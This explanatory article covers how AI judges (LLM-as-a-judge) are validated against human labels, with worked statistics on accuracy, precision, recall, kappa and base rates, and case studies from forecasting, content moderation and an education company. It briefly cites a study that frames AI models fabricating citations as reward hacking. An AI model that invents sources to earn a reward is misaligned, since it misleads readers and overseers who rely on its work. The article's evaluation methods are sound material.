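# Checking AI verdicts against human labels, and what an accuracy target of 95 to 99 percent requires

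## How an AI verdict is checked by hand

A verdict is a decision on one case from a fixed set of answers, such as pass or fail. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now give many verdicts that people used to give. A model used this way is called a judge, an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder". Organisations that rely on a judge often set it an accuracy target, commonly between 95 and 99 percent, and test it by asking people to decide a sample of the same cases by hand. These people are called labellers. Their answers are the reference labels, and the cases they decide form the labelled set.

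### Where judges give verdicts

*LLM judges on trial*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the growing use of AI judges to grade models' answers in safety evaluations. For example, *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models keep to the norms of research integrity when users frame a request in ways that might get around those norms. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded 21,600 replies.

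Judges also flag harmful replies. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models rated whether replies to users who showed signs of psychosis were unsafe, one criterion at a time. Other judges compare a claim with its source. In one test case from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum links to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum, so the correct verdict on factual support is a fail. Judges with web access also resolve forecasting questions by looking up whether the event happened once the date has passed.

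AI judges replaced people in this work because there are too many cases to check by hand. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) alone used a judge with web search to decide 31,980 doubtful citations. Cost was another reason. RAND, an American research institute, found that an automated grader in several cases matched or beat non-expert people at less than a thousandth of the time and money.

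AI judges can make systematic errors. UK AISI mentions studies in which judges favoured longer answers, or answers from models of their own family, and concludes that anyone who wants to use a judge has to test it on the specific task.

### The standard check

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it asks evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. This validation takes five steps.

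Checking a verdict by hand starts with written criteria that both the labellers and the judge will apply. Good criteria settle borderline cases in advance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title joined to another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Where the criteria leave a gap, labellers disagree. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, six models labelled the claims for source relevance and for factual support, and 263 of the 378 decisions on which they split concerned relevance. Most often the topic was right but the facts were wrong, and the relevance criterion gave no clear rule for that case.

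Practical guides disagree about when to write the rubric, the list of conditions for a pass. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, has experts agree on a strict rubric before they label anything. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, which grew out of a course for engineers, recommends reading some cases first and warns that reviewers with an early rubric overlook problems outside it. Either way, the rubric needs to be settled before anyone makes the labels used to score the judge. If it changes partway through, the labellers have to recheck the affected cases.

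The next step is to draw a random sample of the cases the judge will face. If every case is equally likely to be chosen, the share of errors in the sample estimates the share of errors overall. Some studies deliberately sample differently. *GANDR* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing the claims in legal answers, samples 37 claims from each class of verdict so that the rare classes have enough cases to measure. Estimating rates for the full stream of claims from such a balanced sample requires weighting each class by its real frequency.

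The sample must also leave out any case used to build the judge. hamel.dev suggests putting 10 to 20 percent of the labelled examples into the judge's instructions, refining the judge on another 40 to 45 percent, and keeping the rest for one final test. A result on old cases may not hold for new ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, an automatic lookup ran before the judge, and the researchers accepted every citation it confirmed as real. That shortcut had passed a check on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

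Labellers then decide the sampled cases without seeing the verdicts. In *GANDR*, the two law-trained labellers worked in an interface that hid the tool's verdict. For *SciIntBench*, three people independently labelled 1,000 replies with the same rubric as the judges, and the majority answer became the reference label. A person who sees the verdict first may go along with it even when it is wrong, and the comparison then counts the judge's mistake as a match. Chrome for Developers nevertheless suggests a shortcut: a model drafts the labels and experts correct them, which is faster than labelling from scratch. This may be good enough for building a judge, but it weakens a test of one, especially if the judge's own model drafts the labels.

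The fourth step is to compare the AI verdicts with the human labels, counting matches and mismatches by type. The last step is to write the report. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) has a checklist for the report, which includes the judge's exact version, prompt and settings; how the researchers drew the sample; who the labellers were and how well they agreed with one another; how well the judge agreed with them; and an interval around the result.

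The way missing verdicts are counted can change which model agrees more often with people. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8 percent of 997 replies and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5 percent of 973. The rest of the 1,000 replies had no valid verdict to compare. If the missing verdicts are counted as misses, GPT-5.5 moves ahead, with about 90.5 percent against 89.0 for Opus. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which researchers publish an agreement figure and then use it to justify replacing people with the judge.

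### The measures, on 100 invented cases

In this invented example, a judge reads 100 chatbot replies and marks each as harmful or harmless. "Positive" means harmful here. Both practical guides also use the word for the failure that the judge is meant to catch.

| | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict: harmful | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Judge's verdict: harmless | 2 | 87 | 89 |
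| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Five measures come straight from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are really positive: 10 of 100, or 10 percent.
- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are truly correct: 8 + 87 of 100, or 95 percent.
- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real positives that the judge calls positive: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- The true negative rate is the share of real negatives that the judge calls negative: 87 of 90, or 96.7 percent.
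- Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct: 8 of 11, or 72.7 percent.

A judge that is 95 percent accurate can miss one in five harmful replies, and more than a quarter of the replies it flags can be harmless. In an extreme example from Chrome for Developers, 90 percent of the cases are passes, so a judge that always answers "pass" is 90 percent accurate but catches none of the failures.

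Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this kind of luck. It takes the agreement between two raters, subtracts what chance alone would give, and scales the result so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected if both raters assigned their answers at random while keeping their own rates of positive answers. In the invented example, the judge calls 11 percent of replies harmful, and 10 percent really are. By chance, both raters would answer "harmful" in 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.011 of cases and "harmless" in 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.801, so C is 0.812. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.73, compared with 0 for the judge that always answers "pass".

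Kappa depends on how common positives are, so kappas from two studies are not directly comparable when positives are much more common in one than in the other. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that write programs for finding flaws in code, compared verdicts by Claude Opus 5 with the majority vote of three labellers. The two matched on 92.7 percent of 600 cases, less than in the invented example, but kappa was higher, at 0.852. Positives made up a little over half of the cases, so chance agreement was only 0.506.

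An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In the psychosis study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, the majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

All of these calculations require the truth about every case, but a real study has only its reference labels. When researchers fill the columns of the table with labels, the share of matches is the measured agreement, which equals accuracy only if the labels contain no errors. The choice of what to label also limits what a study can measure. The tool in *GANDR* had a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875 at finding legal claims that needed attention. However, the tool had also split each answer into claims, and the labellers saw only those claims,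 so the recall figure excludes any claim the tool dropped while splitting.

### A full example: the FutureSearch study

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on a judge that resolves forecasting questions. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI agents for web research and forecasting. Telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard, resolved questions, according to *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, FutureSearch's summary of the work.

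In the autumn of 2025, the system wrote 14,073 candidate questions, mostly from news articles, and kept 1,499 after filtering. The questions were due to be settled by the end of December. One asked whether at least eight F-16 fighters of a particular type would physically arrive in Bulgaria by then. The judge resolved all 1,499 questions in January 2026.

The judge consisted of three agents that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and could search the web, one of them with a different prompt from the other two. When all three agreed, their answer stood. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, served as tiebreaker. On disputed questions where two of the three Gemini agents agreed, Opus sided with them 74 percent of the time. The possible answers were yes, no and annulment, which was for questions that could not be properly settled under their own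 rules. The judge gave 436 yes answers, 1,058 no answers and 5 annulments, and all 5 annulments came from Opus. Bosse and colleagues report that the Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets at face value, without checking that the question's rules allowed the source.

An expert forecaster hired for the manual check resolved 100 of the questions, chosen uniformly at random. The forecaster used AI assistance and carefully verified its output. Each question took 13 minutes on average and up to 55, for a total of about 22 hours. At the same pace, the full set would have taken roughly 325 hours.

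The expert's answers showed that the judge had made 4 errors. Two were wrong answers: a yes that should have been a no, and a no that should have been a yes. The other two were questions the judge should have annulled but didn't. The expert annulled 3 of the 100 questions because the required data was unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted its collection. The judge annulled only 1 of those 3.

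The study estimates an error rate of 4.9 percent from 4 errors in a sample of 100, rather than 4 percent, because it uses a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior. This prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before the sample is taken into account. Updating it on 4 errors and 96 correct answers gives a distribution whose average is (4 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 4.9 percent, as though the sample held one extra error and one extra correct answer. The middle 95 percent of that distribution runs from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. The abstract reports the estimated error rate as "approximately 95% accuracy".

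That figure mixes two tasks. On the 97 questions that had a proper answer, the judge got 95 right, or 97.9 percent. Its true positive rate for spotting questions that needed annulment was 1 in 3, but there were far too few cases to conclude much from this. The figure also depends on the mix of questions. Bosse and colleagues found that agents struggle with websites that require a form or a search box, and with events that did not happen and would not have been reported if they had. One question asked whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because a lack of search results does not show that nothing happened. A set with more such questions would probably produce more errors.

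One expert produced the reference labels with AI help. If the AI made the same mistakes as the judge, some of the judge's errors went uncounted. Some of the 4 errors counted may also not be the judge's, if the expert mislabeled those cases. It also matters whether the expert reached each answer before seeing the judge's. Even with perfect labels, the interval for accuracy runs from 90.2 to 98.4 percent, which is too wide to settle whether the system "is 95 percent accurate".

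## What an accuracy target of 95 to 99 percent promises

An accuracy target of 95 to 99 percent allows one to five wrong verdicts per hundred across all the cases an AI judges. People who use the verdicts often look at a smaller group, such as the posts the AI flagged, the violations it should have caught, or the twenty verdicts behind one report. The error rate in that group can be far higher than the target allows overall.

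### Targets in practitioners' guides

Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up tests for their AI products, sets no pass mark in his main guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev). He describes a judge he built for the software company Honeycomb to decide whether an AI assistant had turned a user's request into a good database query. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Honeycomb's expert on more than 90 percent of cases. Raw agreement was a fair measure there because about half of the cases were failures. For less balanced samples, Husain recommends measuring precision and recall separately. He also warns that some teams never reach the agreement they want and have to rely more on human labels.

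skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026), an installable version of Husain's method, recommends revising the judge until its true positive rate and true negative rate both exceed 90 percent on the cases set aside for tuning. It also recommends about 100 labelled cases for each type of failure, half of them passes and half fails.

AI Eval's *Trusting your judges* documents a testing tool for the Drupal web-publishing system. The tool applies the same number as a fixed rule, treating a judge as trusted once both rates reach 90 percent. git.cynarski.dev's *Validating Evaluators (Python)* gives a lower threshold of 80 percent for both rates and for accuracy.

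These thresholds are all below 95 percent. A judge with both rates at 90 percent is 90 percent accurate, whatever the mix of cases. No general standard seems to set the 95 to 99 percent range. It looks more like a convention that organisations choose for themselves.

### Accuracy figures from large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content. The European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, however high or low they are. The first reports on a common template were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The largest platforms must report twice a year.

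*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported the figures for its advertisements separately.

| Platform | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 |
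| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7 | 96.3 | 99.96 |

YouTube's system for user content had an accuracy of 98.9 percent, yet it found only 15 of every 10,000 violations. This can happen when violations are rare. If YouTube's figures all describe the same set of cases, about 1.1 percent of those cases were violations. A system that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy, to one decimal place. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent, although its system missed nearly half of the violations.

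The same calculation for TikTok implies that about 96 percent of the cases in its set were violations. If so, TikTok's 91.8 percent and YouTube's 98.9 percent come from such different mixes of violations and non-violations that comparing them is little help in judging which platform moderates better.

Snapchat's recall of 95 percent, precision of 94 percent and accuracy of 84 percent cannot all come from the same set of cases. For every 100 violations caught, that recall means about 5.3 missed violations, and that precision means about 6.4 false flags. That makes 11.7 errors in at least 111.7 cases, so the error rate could be at most 10.5 percent, but an accuracy of 84 percent means an error rate of 16 percent. Averages over different countries or samples might explain the mismatch.

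It is often unclear how a platform measured its accuracy. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025, and the harmonised report for the next six months put it at 91.8 percent. The drop could be due to a new definition or worse moderation. Social Media Today quotes TikTok describing its 97.6 percent figure as the share of automated enforcement decisions "confirmed as correct". This figure measures precision, so it leaves out violations that stayed online. In the quoted description, TikTok does not say who confirmed the decisions or how.

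Even high precision leaves many mistakes when a platform removes millions of uploads. TikTok removed around 104 million in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's report on the company's August update. If precision was still 97.6 percent, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance in particular languages. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

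Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. The error rate for all decisions is probably much lower, because users mostly appeal decisions they believe are wrong.

### Why rare violations produce so many false flags

If 100 of 10,000 posts are violations, a judge that always answers "no violation" is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99 percent accurate. A second judge has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 99 percent. It flags 99 of the 100 violations, but it also flags 1 percent of the 9,900 harmless posts, which is another 99. This judge is also 99 percent accurate, but half of its flags are wrong.

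The general formula for precision, with prevalence written as p, is:

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p))

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The table shows the formula's results for three invented judges as violations become rarer.

| Prevalence | Precision, both rates 99% | Precision, both rates 95% | Precision, both rates 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
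| 10% | 92% | 68% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

A judge that just meets the guides' 90 percent bar on a balanced sample would therefore raise eleven false flags for every correct one if 1 percent of real cases were violations. In the 10,000-post example, a judge that still caught 99 violations could raise only 11 false flags if nine out of ten flags had to be right. That would require a true negative rate of about 99.9 percent.

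### The MagicSchool study

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false flags came to take up most of the analysts' attention at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and school pupils. Each of the company's AI judges looks for one kind of failure in the AI's replies, such as a false factual claim or excessive praise. The judges check replies only after they have been sent, and pass suspected failures to the analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change.

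Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second AI judge re-examined every flag and did not confirm 94 percent of them. The second judge also makes mistakes, so some of those flags may have been right, but the result gave the team reason to look closer. In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day. The team had to spend time establishing that the product itself had not got worse.

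The team then revised 21 judges, using three kinds of change:

- **Repeated runs.** For most judges, the same model reads a case several times, up to five. A flag reaches the main queue only if every run gives a fail, and the process stops at the first pass.
- **A model for each judge.** The team chose between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 according to which worked best for the task.
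- **Softer rubrics.** Some judges now pass any case that is a judgement call. Others require the failure to dominate the reply, or assess the reply as a whole where one item on a checklist used to be enough for a fail.

The judge for excessive praise shows why the rubrics mattered. It used to fail any reply with three phrases of strong praise close together, even if the reply also gave the pupil specific corrections. Under the new rubric, the number of such phrases can count toward a fail but isn't enough on its own.

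The team compared the old and new judges on 2,482 artificial cases. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right, a precision of 0.6 percent. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were right, a precision of 48.9 percent. Both figures are totals for all 21 judges, so the range from 0.6 to 49 percent shows a change over time, not a gap between weak and strong judges.

Part of the gain may not carry over to new cases, because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. The team also checked the two sets of flags differently, combining fixed rules with human assessment for the old flags but having people check all 88 new ones. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43 even though the new judges raised far fewer flags. The new judges may have caught failures that the old ones missed, since the team made parts of some rubrics stricter, or the check of the old flags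 may have dismissed some real failures.

Still, the drop in volume is too large for these problems to explain. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the artificial cases, and only 45 of the new flags were false. Their combined true negative rate was therefore about 99.9 percent, yet about half of their flags were wrong.

Requiring every run to agree before flagging a failure also makes misses more likely. A hypothetical judge that catches 95 percent of failures in a single run would catch only 86 percent if three independent runs all had to agree. To guard against this, the team built a set of 570 severe and unambiguous failures. AI models drafted candidate cases, and people reviewed every one that the team kept. The new judges caught all 570. But some judges were tested on only 12 of these cases, and a judge that catches all 12 could still have a true capture rate as low as 73.5 percent.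 The set also does not measure how many moderate failures the judges miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that guides product changes, but write that the unanimity rule would be wrong for front-line moderation.

### When a report rests on many verdicts

Errors also compound when a conclusion depends on several verdicts. Suppose a report is sound only if all 20 of its verdicts are correct, and errors occur independently. If each verdict is 99 percent accurate, the chance that the whole report is right is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, it is about 36 percent. For 95 percent of reports to be entirely right, each verdict would need to be about 99.7 percent accurate.

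Real errors are rarely independent, since one confusing document can mislead a judge several times in the same report. When errors cluster in a few reports, more reports have no errors. With 20 verdicts per report and 95 percent accuracy per verdict, reports average one error each, but the share with no errors can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. It is 0 if every report contains exactly one error, and 95 percent if the verdicts in each report are either all right or all wrong. At 99 percent accuracy, the range narrows to between 80 and 99 percent.

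The MagicSchool judges show the same effect with false flags. Before the changes, the average judge flagged only 7.7 percent of the artificial cases. But 21 judges read each case, and 84 percent of the cases received at least one flag.

Compounding matters most when a single wrong verdict can change the conclusion, as when a safety case requires every test to pass. A few errors matter less when a report gives only the share of passes, although they may raise or lower that share.

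### A fixed percentage, or a limit for each kind of error

A fixed percentage is the simplest way to define a target. A team can write it down before testing, anyone can check whether the judge met it, and a later drop is easy to notice. It works well in Honeycomb's case, because passes and failures were about equally common. But the same percentage can be trivial to reach on one set of cases and very hard on another. Violations are so rare in YouTube's figures that a judge of user content could meet a 95 percent target while finding almost none of them. On a task where experts often disagree, even a very good judge may fall short.

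Setting separate limits for missed violations and false flags avoids the first problem, and the limits can reflect how much harm each error does. In an invented example, two judges read the same 10,000 posts, of which 100 are violations:

| | Missed violations | False flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 495 | 95.0% |
| Judge B | 20 | 99 | 98.8% |

Judge B is much more accurate, but if a missed violation does 50 times as much harm as a false flag, Judge A's errors do 1 × 50 + 495 = 545 units of harm and Judge B's do 20 × 50 + 99 = 1,099. Judge B is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 21 times as harmful as a false flag.

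The weights are hard to agree on. A parent, a pupil and an analyst with a full queue may disagree about how many false alarms one missed safety failure is worth, and no measurement can settle that. Separate limits also require enough real violations in the labelled set to measure the true positive rate, which takes a lot of labelling when violations are rare.

MagicSchool used this approach without assigning an exact weight to each error. Its four most critical judges, which cover student safety, unhealthy attachment to the AI, discrimination and factual errors, had to catch every severe case in their test sets. For the other judges, the team could accept a lower capture rate if it seemed adequate for the failure in question. Among versions that passed, the team preferred those with fewer flags. By contrast, the 90 percent bar in the practical guides sets the same limit for misses and false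 alarms.

### As good as another labeller

A third kind of target compares the judge with people doing the same job. If the alternative to an AI judge is hiring another labeller, the judge only needs to do as well as that labeller would. This target also adjusts to the task's difficulty, because people make more mistakes and disagree more on hard cases.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argue that the usual measures don't clearly show whether a model can replace people. For example, nobody has established whether 0.6 is a high enough F1 score (a combination of precision and recall). Measuring a judge against the majority label also hides how much individual labellers differ.

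At least three people first label the same 50 to 100 cases as the judge. The test then measures how often the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen labeller, for instance because it is closer to the majority. Calderon and colleagues call this the average advantage probability. A statistical procedure then determines whether the judge is a justified replacement for the human labellers, allowing for its lower cost and greater speed. If it is, researchers can use the judge for the remaining cases.

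Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and the judge all label the same 60 replies. The first step is to check, for each reply, whether Ana's label or the judge's is closer to Ben's and Chloe's. The judge's label is at least as close on 54 replies, or 90 percent. The same comparison gives the judge 85 percent against Ben and 80 percent against Chloe, for an average of 85 percent. But ties count in the judge's favour, and nearly everyone ties on easy replies, so Ana's labels may also be at least as close as the judge's on 90 percent of replies. The statistical test is needed to tell whether the judge really matches the labellers or only scored well by chance in a small sample.

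Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. A single judge picked in advance would be less likely to pass than the best of so many combinations. The result also depends on the labellers, who ranged from crowd-workers to experts. If the labellers are careless, passing means only that the judge is no worse than they are. A judge could also pass while making the most harmful error more often than the labellers do.

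*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, applies a related standard to 54 models. Three people scored each of 1,994 AI-written answers against a known correct answer, giving 1 for a fully right answer, 0.5 for a partly right one and 0 for a wrong one. The labellers first had to reach 80 percent accuracy in a trial, which is well below the targets that organisations often set for judges.

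Each model then had to pass two tests. The first was whether its scores rose and fell with the average human score. The correlation had to be at least 0.80, where 1 means the two move together perfectly, and 36 of the 54 models passed.

A high correlation can hide a consistent bias. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that always scores answers 0.3 points too low. It could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.45, because its scores rarely match theirs. The second step therefore uses kappa. It takes the judge's average kappa with the three people and compares it with the average kappa between the people themselves, which was 0.801:

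z = (κ of the judge − average κ between people) / spread of κ between people

The spread is the standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of people. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1, which means it agrees with the labellers unusually well. A judge with a z below −1 fails. Of the 36 models left, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 failed. GPT-4o passed the first step with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.728.

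The exact border between "human-like" and "super-consistent" models is doubtful, though the ranking is probably a reasonable guide to which models agreed most with the labellers. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, below the human average of 0.801, so its z should be negative, but the paper lists it as 0.61. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes depending on which model joins the group, but their formula uses only the pairs of people, so adding a model would not change the average. The paper also classes GPT-4.5 as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, but classes a model with a lower kappa of 0.804 as super-consistent.

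Human-like performance also does not correspond to any particular accuracy. In a hypothetical pass/fail task with equal numbers of passes and fails, two labellers with a kappa of 0.80 agree on 90 percent of cases. If only 10 percent of the cases are fails, they agree on about 96 percent at the same kappa. A judge that performs like another labeller could therefore miss a 95 percent agreement target on the first task and meet it on the second.

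Han and colleagues see two possible explanations for the four models' super-consistency. The models may be better than individual people at finding the right answer, or they may follow the majority and overlook good reasons for disagreement. Comparing a judge with labellers cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers suggest testing such models on artificial cases where the correct answer is beyond dispute.

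## What makes a human label the right answer

Four things can make a human label correct: a fact someone can look up, a test someone can run, an expert's judgement under a rubric, or majority opinion. "95 percent accurate" means something different for each.

### What a label can rest on

When a label rests on a fact, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether a forecast event happened by its deadline, a verdict is accurate if it matches that fact. If the labellers get the fact wrong, later evidence can correct them, and a judge that disagreed with them may prove right. Checking a fact still requires some conventions, for example on whether a real paper cited with the wrong year counts as real. Facts can also go out of date. In a Hindustan Times opinion piece, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam mentions a chatbot reply in faultless Hindi that cites a procedure replaced three months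 earlier.

Other labels come from a test, such as running a program on known inputs or counting the words in a reply. An accurate verdict is then one that matches the test's result. Code counts words better than people do, but a test may not check what its author had in mind. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched developers set up automatic checks on a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The developers all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One wanted "Nike" left out if the tweet said "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the # sign was gone. Both ended up with the same code, which looked for the # character and matched only the grades of the developer who accepted "Nike".

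Many questions, such as whether a chatbot's feedback would help a struggling pupil, can't be settled by consulting a record or running a test. Organisations then often rely on an expert who applies a rubric. An accurate verdict is the one this expert would give, so changing the expert or the rubric can make the same verdict on the same reply go from right to wrong.

When the question is about people's reactions, such as whether users find a reply rude, the natural standard for an accurate verdict is what most people in a particular group think. The choice of group matters. Tallam points out that a department official knows whether a chatbot has quoted a rule accurately, while a citizen knows whether the instructions are possible to follow. On a question of fact, majority opinion is only evidence, because the majority can be wrong.

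### Reliability and validity

Tallam's main example is a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One labeller passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about whether the chatbot's job is to state the rules or to help the citizen apply, and someone with authority over the chatbot has to settle that.

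Reliability is the degree to which labellers agree, and validity is whether they are judging the right thing. If the organisation ends the disagreement with a rubric that covers only factual accuracy, reliability goes up because the labellers now agree. But they will always pass a factually accurate answer, even one that could lead a citizen to lose the benefit.

In an invented example, labellers check 100 of the chatbot's answers under this rubric. They all pass the same 90 answers and fail the same 10, which get the eligibility rules wrong. The judge gives the same verdict as the labellers on all 100, so measured agreement is 100 percent and kappa is 1. But 20 of the 90 passed answers omit the deadline. If the chatbot is supposed to help people apply, those 20 are failures too, so the judge is 80 percent accurate and catches 10 of the 30 failures. Labelling another thousand answers under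 the same rubric would not reveal the problem.

Labellers can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the rubric. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed AI answers sometimes all gave the same score but explained it differently. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant. An AI judge that favoured the same kind of answer would match these labels well.

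It is therefore worth finding out why people disagree before taking a vote. *APTER* (2026), which presents a method for training models with expert criteria, has experts examine each kind of disagreement with the judge and decide whether the model's response really failed, the judge made a mistake, the rubric for that question was flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubric need to change. The missing deadline is a flaw in the rubric, which Tallam recommends correcting. Published studies often do not report whether anyone looked into the disagreements. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation, in which more than half did not report whether the labellers agreed and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

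### Criteria that change during grading

An organisation may not think of the deadline until someone reads an answer without one. Shankar and colleagues call this kind of change criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are.

They observed it in nine software practitioners who had built products with language models. Each used a tool called EvalGen on 100 tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known entities from each tweet and described each one in a sentence. EvalGen suggested criteria for a good output, which the participants could edit or delete. It then generated several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the participants gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes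 and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output with an extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead tried to stay consistent with earlier grades, and twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine.

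Even a small change in the criterion can use up the whole error allowance of a 95 percent target. In an invented example, 6 of 100 outputs contain two proper nouns and one ordinary noun, so they fail the strict criterion but pass the relaxed one. A judge that applies the strict criterion perfectly would match only 94 percent of the labels made under the relaxed one.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people start grading. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep coming up that existing rules do not settle. Their study cannot establish such a general claim, because it observed nine people in one short session, mostly on a task the researchers gave them. A team that has worked on its own product for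 a year may have much firmer criteria. The study does show that criteria can drift quickly, even on a task as simple as finding names in tweets.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested for criteria drift in nutrition and maths teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models each wrote criteria for three tasks, first after reading only the prompt and again after seeing outputs. The criteria did drift, and they became more alike because all three groups based their later criteria on features of the outputs. Experts had often come up with their criteria from the prompt alone. After seeing the outputs, experts and users added criteria in response to errors and gaps, but the models did not. The researchers warn that relying only on models could produce criteria that fit flawed responses.

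This is a danger in the deadline case. If every answer omits the deadline, nothing in the answers will remind a labeller of it. An official who knows the scheme could put the deadline in the rubric before reading any answers. Some practical guides advise reading cases first, which is good for finding unexpected errors but may be worse for finding things that are always missing.

A sensible compromise is to write a first rubric from knowledge of the task, then revise it after reading real outputs. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a similar process. It starts with a baseline rubric that covers the product's requirements, and experts then criticise actual outputs. A language model uses their comments to strengthen existing criteria, and adds new ones only where the comments expose a gap.

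Labels can change even when the criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds, and the participants did not know that it would. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be due to chance. The participants also gave about the same importance to originality, clarity and other qualities in both rounds.

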